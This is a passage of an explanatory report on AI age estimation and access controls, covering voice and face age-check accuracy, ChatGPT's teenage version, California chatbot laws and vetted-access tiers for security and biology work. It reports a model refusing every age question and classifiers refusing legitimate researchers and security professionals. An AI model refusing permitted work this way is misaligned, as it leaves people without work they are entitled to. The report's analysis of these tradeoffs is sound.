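| Ages 5–10, spontaneous | 9.5% (14.3%) | – | 39.5% (64.3%) |
| Ages 5–10, scripted, with background noise | 6.1% (67.9%) | – | 17.4% (82.1%) |
| Ages 8–11, 30 seconds | 11.6% (23.1%) | 2.5% (4.1%) | 5.0% (12.0%) |
| Ages 8–11, 6 seconds | 15.5% (32.0%) | 42.5% (48.5%) | 29.7% (48.4%) |

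The rates range from 2.5 to 42.5 percent, and only three of the twelve meet the 5 percent limit. On the over-18 question, ten of the twelve exceed the 1 percent limit, even though every child was at least seven years under 18.

The row with background noise shows that most children can pass despite a low error rate per answer if they get enough attempts. Gemini was wrong in only 6.1 percent of its answers, but it was tested on each child 27 times, three times under each of nine noise conditions. Nineteen of the 28 children, or 67.9 percent, passed at least once. If the errors had been independent, about 82 percent would have passed, so the errors were somewhat concentrated on particular children. An app that lets a child retry until the check succeeds would be vulnerable to this kind of failure.

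Repeating the question and taking the majority answer helps in some conditions. In the noise test, Gemini's majority answer was not wrong for any child. But on the six-second classroom clips, the majority answer was wrong for 12 to 38 percent of children, depending on the model, so repeating the question would not have corrected those errors.

Gemini's average estimates for the scripted clips rose with the children's true ages (correlation 0.54), so the voices contained some information about age. But its estimates were off by 1.5 years on average. Guessing 7 for every child would have been off by only 1.1 years.

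The models often did worse with transcripts than with audio. Given only the text of the 30-second clips, Gemini and GPT-4o each judged the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13 in 52 percent of answers. With transcripts of six seconds of speech, Gemini's rate rose to 74 percent. Many voice products still transcribe speech before the language model receives it, so the model loses the most useful evidence of the speaker's age.

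The study included no teenagers or adults, so it can't show how often the models would mistake an adult for a child, and a model that answered "no" to everything would have had a perfect score. It also didn't test software designed to estimate age from speech. Six seconds may be too little for any method, or these models may be bad at the task. Human listeners in an earlier study estimated children's ages from single syllables with an average error of about 1.8 years, which suggests that short clips can be useful.

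### Three failures without an error message

Stewart and colleagues also found three faults that could have disabled a real age check without anyone noticing. In each case, the software kept returning normal-looking responses.

The first fault was in version 0.4.0 of Google's client library, which prepared the audio for Gemini. Programs often convert sound files into text characters for transmission, using an encoding called base64. The library applied this encoding twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string instead of a recording. It still returned confident estimates for 70 of 84 scripted clips, and it described the voices of children aged 5 to 10 as deep and mature. The average estimate was 36.8 years, against a true average of 7.4.

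The researchers spent months looking for the cause in the recordings. They matched the audio settings of the two collections, removed noise from one and added it to the other, but every test sent its audio through the same faulty library. They found the fault only when they captured the transmitted data. One recording of a 7-year-old took up 472,080 characters when sent with the old version of the library and 354,060 with a newer one, a ratio of exactly four to three. With the newer version, Gemini's estimate of that child's age fell from 48 to 7.

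The second fault appeared when OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026 and replaced it with gpt-audio. The old model had answered most questions about the 30-second classroom recordings. On the voice-assistant recordings, the new one refused to answer the over-13 question all 924 times, and did the same with the over-18 question. When asked for an age, it sometimes offered to help and requested the clip it had already been sent. The researchers couldn't rule out another transmission fault. Either way, a company that had tested its age check on the old model could no longer rely on the result.

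The third fault was that the models gave contradictory answers, which an operator who asks only one question will not discover. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers about the same clip, the speaker was classified as over 18 but not over 13. Nemotron's answers about whether a speaker was over 13 also conflicted with its age estimates. For the spontaneous voice-assistant clips, it classified the child as over 13 in 39.5 percent of cases but estimated an age over 13 in only 8.9 percent. For the six-second transcripts, its average estimate was 22.4 years, yet it answered "over 13" only 1.2 percent of the time.

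A company can guard against the first two faults by checking that the transmitted file decodes to the right sound, and by repeating its tests on a schedule and whenever the model changes. The library, the connection and the model version all affect the answer, so a test result for "the model" is not enough.

### Missing answers and second questions

GPT-4o had the study's highest error rate for audio, 42.5 percent on six-second clips, but that figure excludes most of the attempts. The researchers asked it the over-13 question 750 times and got 259 usable answers, 110 of them wrong. Of the other 491 attempts, 284 ended in technical errors, 166 in refusals and 41 in unclear answers. A real service still has to treat a user as a child or an adult when the model gives no usable answer.

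| Treatment of the 491 missing answers | Calculation | Children treated as over 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 110 / 259 | 42.5% |
| Fail-safe: treat the user as a child | 110 / 750 | 14.7% |
| Fail-open: treat the user as an adult | (110 + 491) / 750 | 80.1% |

The model's ability to judge age is the same in all three rows. For gpt-audio, which never answered, the error rate is 0 percent under a fail-safe rule and 100 percent under a fail-open one. A published error rate therefore means little without the rule for counting missing answers. The fail-safe figure also looks better than it would in use, because the study had no adults. During a technical outage, a fail-safe service would give every adult the children's version.

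Asking a second question reduces errors among the answers the model gives. Stewart and colleagues tried a rule that treats a user as over 13 only if the model answers "yes" to the over-13 question and also estimates an age of at least 13. For audio, this brought the error rate below 3 percent in ten of twelve cases. Nemotron's error rate on the spontaneous clips fell from 39.5 to 6.6 percent. The rule worked because the model tended to get the two questions wrong on different clips.

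Adults must also pass both questions, and the study couldn't measure how often the rule would wrongly refuse them. The rule doubles the number of calls to the model, and children can still get through by trying repeatedly. On the six-second classroom clips, 23.6 percent of children got past both of Nemotron's questions at least once in three tries. Asking two questions also can't make up for input that reveals little about age. With six-second transcripts, Gemini got both questions wrong 41 percent of the time.

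### Faces near the age limit

Age estimation from faces is more mature, and researchers have tested it on far more people. The software estimates age from features such as skin texture and bone structure, which change with age but also differ between people of the same age. Lighting, glasses and facial expression can also change the estimate.

Hanaoka and colleagues tested age-estimation programs on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself every day since 2000. From one day to the next, the estimates changed by an average of about one to three years, depending on the program. Most programs also overestimated his age, often by around five years. In a one-minute video of another man, the estimates changed as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses. A 17-year-old who fails a check may therefore pass on another try with a different expression.

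NIST's tables from August 2025 cover 33 programs. With a challenge age of 25, the best program passed 1.9 percent of 17-year-olds without requiring a document, and the worst passed 52 percent. For 14-year-olds, the range was 0.1 to 25 percent. These figures come from photographs taken in immigration offices under controlled conditions. Most programs had larger average errors on webcam pictures from border crossings, which are probably closer to a selfie taken at home.

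Newer programs are improving, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which puts the lowest false positive rate for a challenge age of 25 at 1.7 percent in NIST's update of May 15, 2026. The article doesn't specify which ages that rate covers, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figures.

A seven-year gap between the legal limit and the challenge age hides much of the software's error. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports results without such a gap. The scheme, a British certification body, ran the Australian trial, in which school students and test shoppers tried commercial products. The table shows, for each true age, the share of people that six companies' products judged to be at least 16.

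| True age | Under 13 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed as 16 or over | 25% | 38% | 59% | 73% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

The products let in nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds and turned away 14 percent of 16-year-olds. If the estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds should have passed, so the software must have tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. At a limit of 13, the products let in 63 percent of 12-year-olds and turned away 24 percent of 13-year-olds.

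The results at 16 would have been worse if the testers had not excluded two companies for consistently poor performance. The report's text gives wrong denial rates of 8.5 percent for 16-year-olds and 2.6 percent for 17-year-olds, but its table gives 13.9 and 8.7 percent.

### Differences by sex and skin tone

Most of the programs NIST tested wrongly granted access to girls more often than to boys. The error rates also varied with region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. NIST doesn't try to measure skin tone from the photographs, partly because the programs may respond to many other features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows.

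At a challenge age of 25, one of the most accurate programs, from Regula, passed about 7 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 0.3 percent of boys from the same region, and none of the East European boys in the sample. One of Innovatrics's programs passed 17 percent of the East African girls and 2 percent of the boys. Some programs showed the opposite pattern, so an operator has to examine the particular product.

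The Australian trial did compare skin tones. The average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for the darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged these differences acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", a US benchmark for discrimination in employment, because no group's error was more than 25 percent above the average or 20 percent below it. The scheme concluded there was no significant evidence of systemic disparity.

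That test can miss the differences that matter most for access. An average error treats an estimate three years too low the same as one three years too high, but only the second lets a child in. For this reason, Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using average error to judge age checks. The Australian report mentions more false positives among users with darker skin and lower accuracy for female-presenting users near the age limits. It also notes that too few Indigenous Australians were tested to draw firm conclusions.

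The Guardian analysed the trial's data and reached a different conclusion. It found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Young people from these groups were more likely to pass as over the age limit, and older people were more likely to fail the check.

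### What a buffer age costs

The Australian trial uses the term "buffer age" for what NIST calls a challenge age. Raising it stops more under-age users but also sends more adults to a second check. The table shows this at a legal limit of 18 for one of Idemia's programs, which is among the most accurate in NIST's 2025 tables. The first two result columns use NIST's weighted measures of wrong grants and wrong denials. The last column shows how many adults a perfect estimator would challenge if adults of every age from 18 to 71 were equally common.

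| Buffer age | Under-age users passed | Adults challenged | Adults a perfect estimator would challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.5% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.4% | 18.5% |
| 31 | Below 0.1% | 25.1% | 24.1% |

The buffer causes almost all the inconvenience, so better software helps adults mainly by letting the operator choose a smaller buffer. The weighted measure also overstates the protection for the oldest minors, since this program passed 1.9 percent of 17-year-olds at 25.

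The Age Check Certification Scheme says wrong grants approach zero once the estimate reaches 21 or 22 for a limit of 18, 19 or 20 for a limit of 16, and 16 for a limit of 13. NIST's results suggest this depends heavily on the product. At a buffer age of 22, the weighted rate of wrong grants ranged from 1.5 to 50 percent across products.

The Australian report's argument for its buffers is questionable. The products correctly passed at least 95 percent of eligible users only at higher true ages, and the report concludes that operators should raise the threshold to match. A higher threshold improves protection against younger users, but it also makes it harder for eligible users to pass, and those it rejects can get in only if the service offers another way to prove their age.

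A buffer age is a particular problem for limits below 18. With a limit of 16 and a buffer age of 19, every 16-, 17- and 18-year-old would be sent to a second check, even if the estimator were perfect. An adult who looks young can usually show a driving licence or passport, but younger users are less likely to have official identification, according to the trial's report.

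## Age-based restrictions in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026. At first, accounts predicted to belong to someone under 18 mainly got content filters. Since August 18, they have been moved into ChatGPT for Teens, which also has study tools, break reminders and more controls for parents. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media for families, tested the new version and describes it in *ChatGPT for Teens* as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that run on the ordinary chatbot.

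### How an account reaches the teenage version

Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teenage version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). For everyone else, including users who say they are adults, the predictor uses the stated age along with the topics, hours and account history described earlier.

| What OpenAI has to go on | Version the account gets |
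|---|---|
| The user states an age of 13 to 17 | Teenage |
| The predictor estimates that the user is under 18 | Teenage, unless the user proves otherwise |
| The predictor is unsure or has too little information | Teenage, according to OpenAI's stated policy |
| The predictor estimates that the user is an adult | Adult, until a later prediction changes this |
| Persona, the outside verification company, confirms that the user is 18 or over | Adult, with no further predictions |

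Besides gore and romantic roleplay, the teenage version limits sexual and violent roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Under OpenAI's rules, the model also should not use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. The user can't turn the content filter off. Common Sense Media found no detectable difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, so an adult whom the predictor mistakes for a teenager gets much the same treatment as a 13-year-old.

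When a new prediction moves an adult account into the teenage version, the owner receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. The account keeps working in the meantime, and its settings show which category it is in.

In January, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the under-18 experience would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. The current rules are more limited. Adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them to the under-18 experience, but OpenAI tells others to check whether the option is available for their account. Because of a fault, the mobile apps also show the option to some people who can't use it.

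Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days. OpenAI never receives the images but does receive a date of birth or an estimated age. That is more than the yes-or-no result that TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described at the January launch.

### The reported 12 percent error rate

OpenAI has not published how often its predictor is wrong. The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays that report, the system had at times classed about 12 percent of minors as adults, and about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. Together, these figures imply that about 12 million minors had adult access.

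That calculation assumes that the 12 percent is a share of minors, and that an error rate OpenAI saw at some point before March still applies to live users. "At times" suggests that the rate varied, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the model.

It also assumes that the predictor decides the outcome for all 100 million minors. Those who give their real age go into the teenage version whatever the predictor estimates. If half of the 100 million give their real age and the predictor misses 12 percent of the rest, 6 million have adult access. But minors who lie about their age may be harder to detect. If the predictor misses 40 percent of those who lie, 20 million have adult access.

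The 100 million figure is uncertain too. Some young people use ChatGPT without logging in, so the predictor has no account to examine. If OpenAI counts minors with the same predictor, the count leaves out those it missed. The number of users has probably also grown since March. NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI* put the weekly total at 1.2 billion by autumn.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports a different figure, an error rate of about 10 percent in internal testing, and interprets it as one in ten users. This may be the same number rounded, or it may also count adults classed as minors.

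Even an exact average wouldn't show how the error rate varies by age. A 12 percent rate could mean that the predictor misses 12 percent of minors at every age, or that it misses 2 percent of 13-year-olds and 25 percent of 17-year-olds. The second would be much less worrying, since a 17-year-old is within a year of having adult access. OpenAI hasn't published results by age, its threshold or how much activity a prediction requires. When the teenage version launched, Torney and Radesky also asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age (*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*).

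The error rate for adults is just as important, because adults far outnumber minors. Suppose ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, 100 million of them are minors, and the predictor catches 88 percent of the minors. The table shows how the outcome depends on the error rate for adults, which is unpublished.

| Adults wrongly classed as minors | Number of adults affected | Share of "under 18" predictions that are correct |
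|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 million | 89% |
| 5% | 55 million | 62% |
| 12% | 132 million | 40% |

At a rate of just 1 percent, wrong denials would be almost as numerous as the 12 million wrong grants in the headline figure.

### Test accounts that stayed in the adult version

Common Sense Media tried to trigger the predictor in August and September 2026, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

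The chatbot's replies acknowledged that the user was a minor and in some cases gave the correct age, but the account kept its adult settings. Evidently this information either didn't reach the system that sets permissions or wasn't enough to change the settings. Parents who saw such a reply could easily assume that the protections were on.

The test used too few accounts to yield an error rate, and adults wrote the prompts. Its results are still hard to reconcile with a predictor that misses only 12 percent of minors. If misses were independent, the chance of missing even three accounts in a row would be less than 0.2 percent. But these misses were probably correlated, because one team wrote similar prompts for every account.

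The predictor may need more than a week of activity, or it may give a lot of weight to a stated age of 19. Both explanations fit poorly with OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when information is incomplete, because a week-old account containing a 13-year-old's homework seems like a clear case for caution.

### What a missed minor loses

A minor who stays in the adult version doesn't get the content filter, the limits on roleplay or the break reminders. They may also see advertisements, which OpenAI says it doesn't show in the teenage version. How much harm this does depends on how well the teenage version works.

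In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT refused every request for explicit sexual or romantic roleplay from teenage accounts, before and after the August launch. The organization's clinical reviewers judged many of ChatGPT's answers about eating disorders and self-harm to be sound.

Other protections were weaker. Child psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. ChatGPT gave one for 77 percent of them before the launch and 74 percent after. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, while the share that encouraged talking to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the new settings may not have caused these differences.

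Parents who link their account to their child's are supposed to receive an alert if the child seems to be at serious risk. Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen new pairs of linked accounts and held conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts only start working about three hours after accounts are linked, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

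The testers did receive a few alerts on accounts with weeks of such conversations. They concluded that the alerts depend on a history of such conversations, which would make them least useful when a teenager first mentions a crisis.

In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI programmes, says the new version for teenagers "isn't actually acting that differently" from the previous teenage version. Nobody has published a similar comparison of the teenage and adult versions, which would show how much protection minors lose when the classifier mistakes them for adults.

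### Adults who have to prove their age

Adults began complaining during OpenAI's early tests of age prediction, before the full rollout. TechRadar reported that the system had put "more than a few" adult subscribers into the teenage version, and suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics made this more likely. The complaints show that the error happens but not how often, since correctly classified users have no reason to post about it.

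Many of these users minded losing functions less than being asked to verify their age with a selfie. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," wrote one Reddit user, and another threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for one. OpenAI doesn't force anyone to verify after an ordinary age prediction, because the account still works with teenage protections. But an adult novelist who needs a violent scene has to either do without it or send a stranger a picture of her face.

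Age prediction reduces users' privacy even when it is right, because finding minors requires OpenAI to analyse the behaviour of everyone who hasn't verified their age. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* objects that this means accumulating ever more data about users, partly to improve the predictor. Verifying with Persona ends the analysis but involves a different kind of data collection. Users who want neither can email OpenAI to object, but the help page lists no setting that turns prediction off.

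ChatGPT notifies adults whom it wrongly classifies as minors. It sends no notice when it classifies a minor as an adult, so that error lasts until a later prediction corrects it or a parent notices.

### When the same prediction unlocks erotic content

OpenAI originally planned to use age checks both to protect minors and to give adults more freedom. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, under the principle of treating "adult users like adults". The feature became known as adult mode. It would produce only text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

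Adult mode would have made the same prediction error more harmful. If the age predictor currently classifies a 14-year-old as an adult, the child gets the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which still restricts erotic content. With adult mode, the child could have had sexual conversations with the chatbot.

The formula from earlier shows how this should affect the threshold. If leaving a minor in the adult version does 4 times as much harm as wrongly restricting an adult, OpenAI should restrict accounts that are more than 20 percent likely to belong to a minor. If erotica raises that to 49 times, the threshold falls to 2 percent. An account that is 10 percent likely to belong to a minor would then get the teenage version instead of the adult one.

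The difference is greatest for new accounts. If 100 million of 1.2 billion users are minors, an account OpenAI knows nothing about has roughly an 8 percent chance of belonging to a minor. New users would start in the adult version if the threshold were 20 percent, but with restrictions if it were 2 percent. Adults would then have to verify their age or wait until OpenAI had enough evidence that they were adults.

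OpenAI described its fail-safe default to Fortune (2025) while it was planning adult mode. The default helps only when the predictor's confidence is low. If the 12 percent were minors whom the predictor had classed as adults with high confidence, the default would not have protected them.

A company can avoid the problem by using a different check for each permission. It could use age prediction to decide who gets extra protection, but require an identity document for access to erotica. Minors would then need a borrowed or forged document, not just a classifier error, to get access, but every adult who wanted the feature would have to identify themselves. Reports differ on which approach OpenAI intended. Altman spoke of verified adults, while The Next Web says the plan relied on age prediction rather than firm identity checks.

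### Why OpenAI postponed adult mode

OpenAI first aimed to release adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In January, it briefed its advisory council on wellbeing and AI, whose members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

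In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode without giving a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). At that stage, OpenAI still said adult mode was coming.

*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had put the chatbot on hold indefinitely and wanted long-term research on sexual conversations and emotional attachment before making any decision. The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, described objections from staff and from investors who saw a large risk to the company's reputation for little gain.

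Age prediction was therefore only one of several problems. The Next Web also reports that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter out. Even a perfect age predictor would not have solved that problem or addressed the advisers' worry about adults becoming dependent.

The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still applied its ordinary restrictions to adults who asked for erotica.

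### What the law requires

California has the most specific rules on minors and chatbots. Its first such law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. TechInformed reports that the law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI, to follow a protocol when users mention self-harm, and to remind minors every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The duties towards minors apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives operators little reason to find out users' ages.

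A second law, SB 1119, removes that incentive. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and its main duties take effect in July 2027. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

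According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, California law requires operators to either determine each user's age by one of several specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. This plausibly includes ChatGPT, though the law exempts certain business, research and educational tools.

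The law will also make a wrong denial more harmful. By default, a child's account must have no lasting memory of conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16, and no push notifications. It must also limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. An adult whom a classifier mistakes for a child could lose access in the middle of a working day and, with no parent's account to lift the limit, would have to prove their age.

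From January 2027, another Californian law will require operating system makers to ask for age information when someone sets up a device, and to tell apps, including chatbots, on request whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws*. The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* notes that the original version, which OpenAI also supported, relies on parents to enter their children's ages and doesn't require photo identification. This should help chatbots recognise children whose parents set up their phones, but a child who borrows an adult's tablet will be identified as an adult.

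In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that carry pornography to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks. The Act as passed exempts content that consists only of text from this requirement, so it might not have applied to adult mode as OpenAI planned it. In January 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, issued guidance that lists technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness as criteria for these checks but doesn't set a maximum error rate.

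The National Law Review's account of SB 1119 mentions specified methods of determining age but no permitted error rate. The law requires independent child-safety audits from 2029, but without a numerical limit, an auditor who found that a system missed 12 percent of minors would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

### Checking everyone or protecting everyone

The two options in SB 1119, determining users' ages or protecting all users, correspond to two proposals from child-safety advocates. Koh (2026) argues for the first in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*. Koh argues that safeguards that depend on an optional account and an unchecked date of birth will miss many of the children they are meant to protect, and that if only some companies check ages, young users will move to the chatbots that don't. Koh points to Singapore, where app stores must already stop under-18s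 from downloading dating apps and other unsuitable apps.

Singapore's mandatory age checks can use face scans or analysis of online behaviour instead of documents. Users then don't have to hand over identification, but their age is again estimated, and the estimate can be wrong. The consequences of an error depend on the company. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use Claude and closes accounts that appear to belong to them, so an adult it mistakes for a minor loses the whole service, not just some of its content.

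The second proposal, from the same article, is to make youth safety filters the default for everyone. Zhang Renwen, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University, suggests this because harmful conversations can hurt adults too. The approach suits protections that few adults would object to, such as crisis referrals or reminders that the chatbot isn't a person, but it is much harder to justify for a ban on violent fiction or a two-hour daily limit.

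Common Sense Media would go further than either. It wants OpenAI to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work, and to treat every user as a minor until OpenAI has verified that they are an adult. That would shut out most of the minors the predictor now misses, along with about a billion adults until they proved their age.

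## Exemptions for verified users and roles

An adult who proves their age to ChatGPT no longer depends on its age predictor, because the rule depends only on age. There is no equivalent proof for users asking about hacking or biology, because no document shows what someone will do with an answer. A company can still check who a person is and what work they do. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes, which loosen restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have reviewed.

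A better classifier can't replace verifying users, because a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang can ask about the same flaw in the same words and get the same score. This overlap is common, and Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* acknowledges that many security professionals do legitimate work in its dual-use category.

### One question, with and without a certificate

Wybitul's design ties each category of content to a credential and refuses dual-use requests from anyone without it. To set the categories, experts would divide a subject into pieces small enough to control separately. For growing a dangerous pathogen, the pieces might be obtaining, cultivating and purifying it, and operating the specialised equipment. The experts would then judge how often each piece serves harmful and harmless purposes, and set the credential accordingly. The Chemical Weapons Convention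 offers a partial precedent, because its lists cover the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

Wybitul estimates that the identity check for moderately risky categories would cost less than $2 per user. The check would mainly deter misuse and leave a record for investigators.

For example, Wybitul's question about a virus's surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Suppose the classifier recognises 95 percent of such questions, 80 percent of legitimate researchers hold the certificate, and 2 percent of attackers have a genuine, borrowed or forged one.

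| Policy | Researchers refused | Attackers answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse every question the classifier recognises | 95% | 5% |
| Require the certificate for those questions | 19% | 6.9% |

In the example, a company that now refuses the question could use the certificate to answer most researchers with little loss of safety, since only an extra 1.9 percent of attackers would get an answer. Wybitul argues that safety need not suffer at all if the requirements are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. A stricter certificate would reduce the 1.9 percent in the example, but fewer researchers would have one.

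If a company now answers the question, requiring the certificate would stop most attackers, but it would also shut out 19 percent of researchers and give the rest paperwork. Wybitul thinks this tradeoff is already worthwhile in pathogen biology, estimating that even a crude rule covering every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. However, nearly all of that burden would fall on people who work with pathogens.

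Credentials also fail differently from classifiers. If an attacker splits a harmful project into five questions, a stolen certificate unlocks all five at once. Without the certificate, the attacker needs the classifier to miss every question. If it misses each with an independent probability of 5 percent, the chance that it misses all five on a first try is about 1 in 3 million.

### Anthropic's tiers for security work

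In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the original single level of access in its programme for security professionals with three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The tiers loosen the hacking restrictions that apply to the public, and they cover Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Mythos models from 5.1 onwards.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
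|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

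Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government ID and describe their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access also needs a professional credential, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, advertises its services and has done recent work for a client. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

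A company's own attack team has to name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This is the closest the programme comes to checking purpose, but the confirmation covers only the team's general practice. Claude still can't tell whether the team has permission to attack the server in a particular request.

Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last restriction applies only to people who reveal their intent. The ban on denial-of-service attacks applies even to a company that wants to test how its own website would cope with one.

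Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block security work that an approved user's tier allows. The exemption applies only to cybersecurity, so an approved analyst who asks about virology is subject to the same biology safeguards as anyone else.

### A separate programme for biology

Biologists had more to gain from an exemption, because Fable 5 diverted most questions about their work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a programme, developed with the US government, to give scientists access to the advanced biology abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. Enrolment was due to open soon afterwards.

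Later that month, Arab48's *أنثروبيك" تنقل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "التجارب البيولوجيّة* (2026) described a Life Sciences Verification Program, which appears to be part of the same effort. The program gives specialists adjusted safeguards for drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing.

A list of professions like this leaves a hard judgement to the reviewers. Making live vaccines and studying how viruses evade vaccines are both biological research, but they require different knowledge, and the knowledge needed for the second is much more dangerous if misused. Wybitul's finer categories would let a company unlock one kind of knowledge without the other.

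Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these decisions. According to Arab48, the company has set up a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area for early-stage drug discovery. Some of the researchers it vets may therefore be its competitors.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers above the standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as malware analysis and checking patches, and Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised attacks on systems. The table shows what OpenAI says each tier unlocks.

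| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

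Daybreak stays off until the user switches it on. This reduces the damage from carelessness or a hijacked session, but a user who forgets to switch it on gets a refusal that looks like a classifier's mistake.

OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy applies in both tiers. It bans compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, and it covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given. A classifier could recognise much of what is on Anthropic's list from a request, but OpenAI's ban depends largely on whether the person has permission, which the text usually doesn't show.

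### Mistakes about people

A company that vets its users also makes mistakes, and when attackers are rare, most of the people it rejects can be honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of whom are attackers, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the honest applicants and 5 percent of the attackers. They approve 8,910 honest people and 5 attackers. They reject 990 honest people and 95 attackers, so about 91 percent of the rejections are mistakes.

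Those mistakes can be hard to reverse. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI says it sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but if that fails, its support staff can't override the decision or explain which check the applicant failed.

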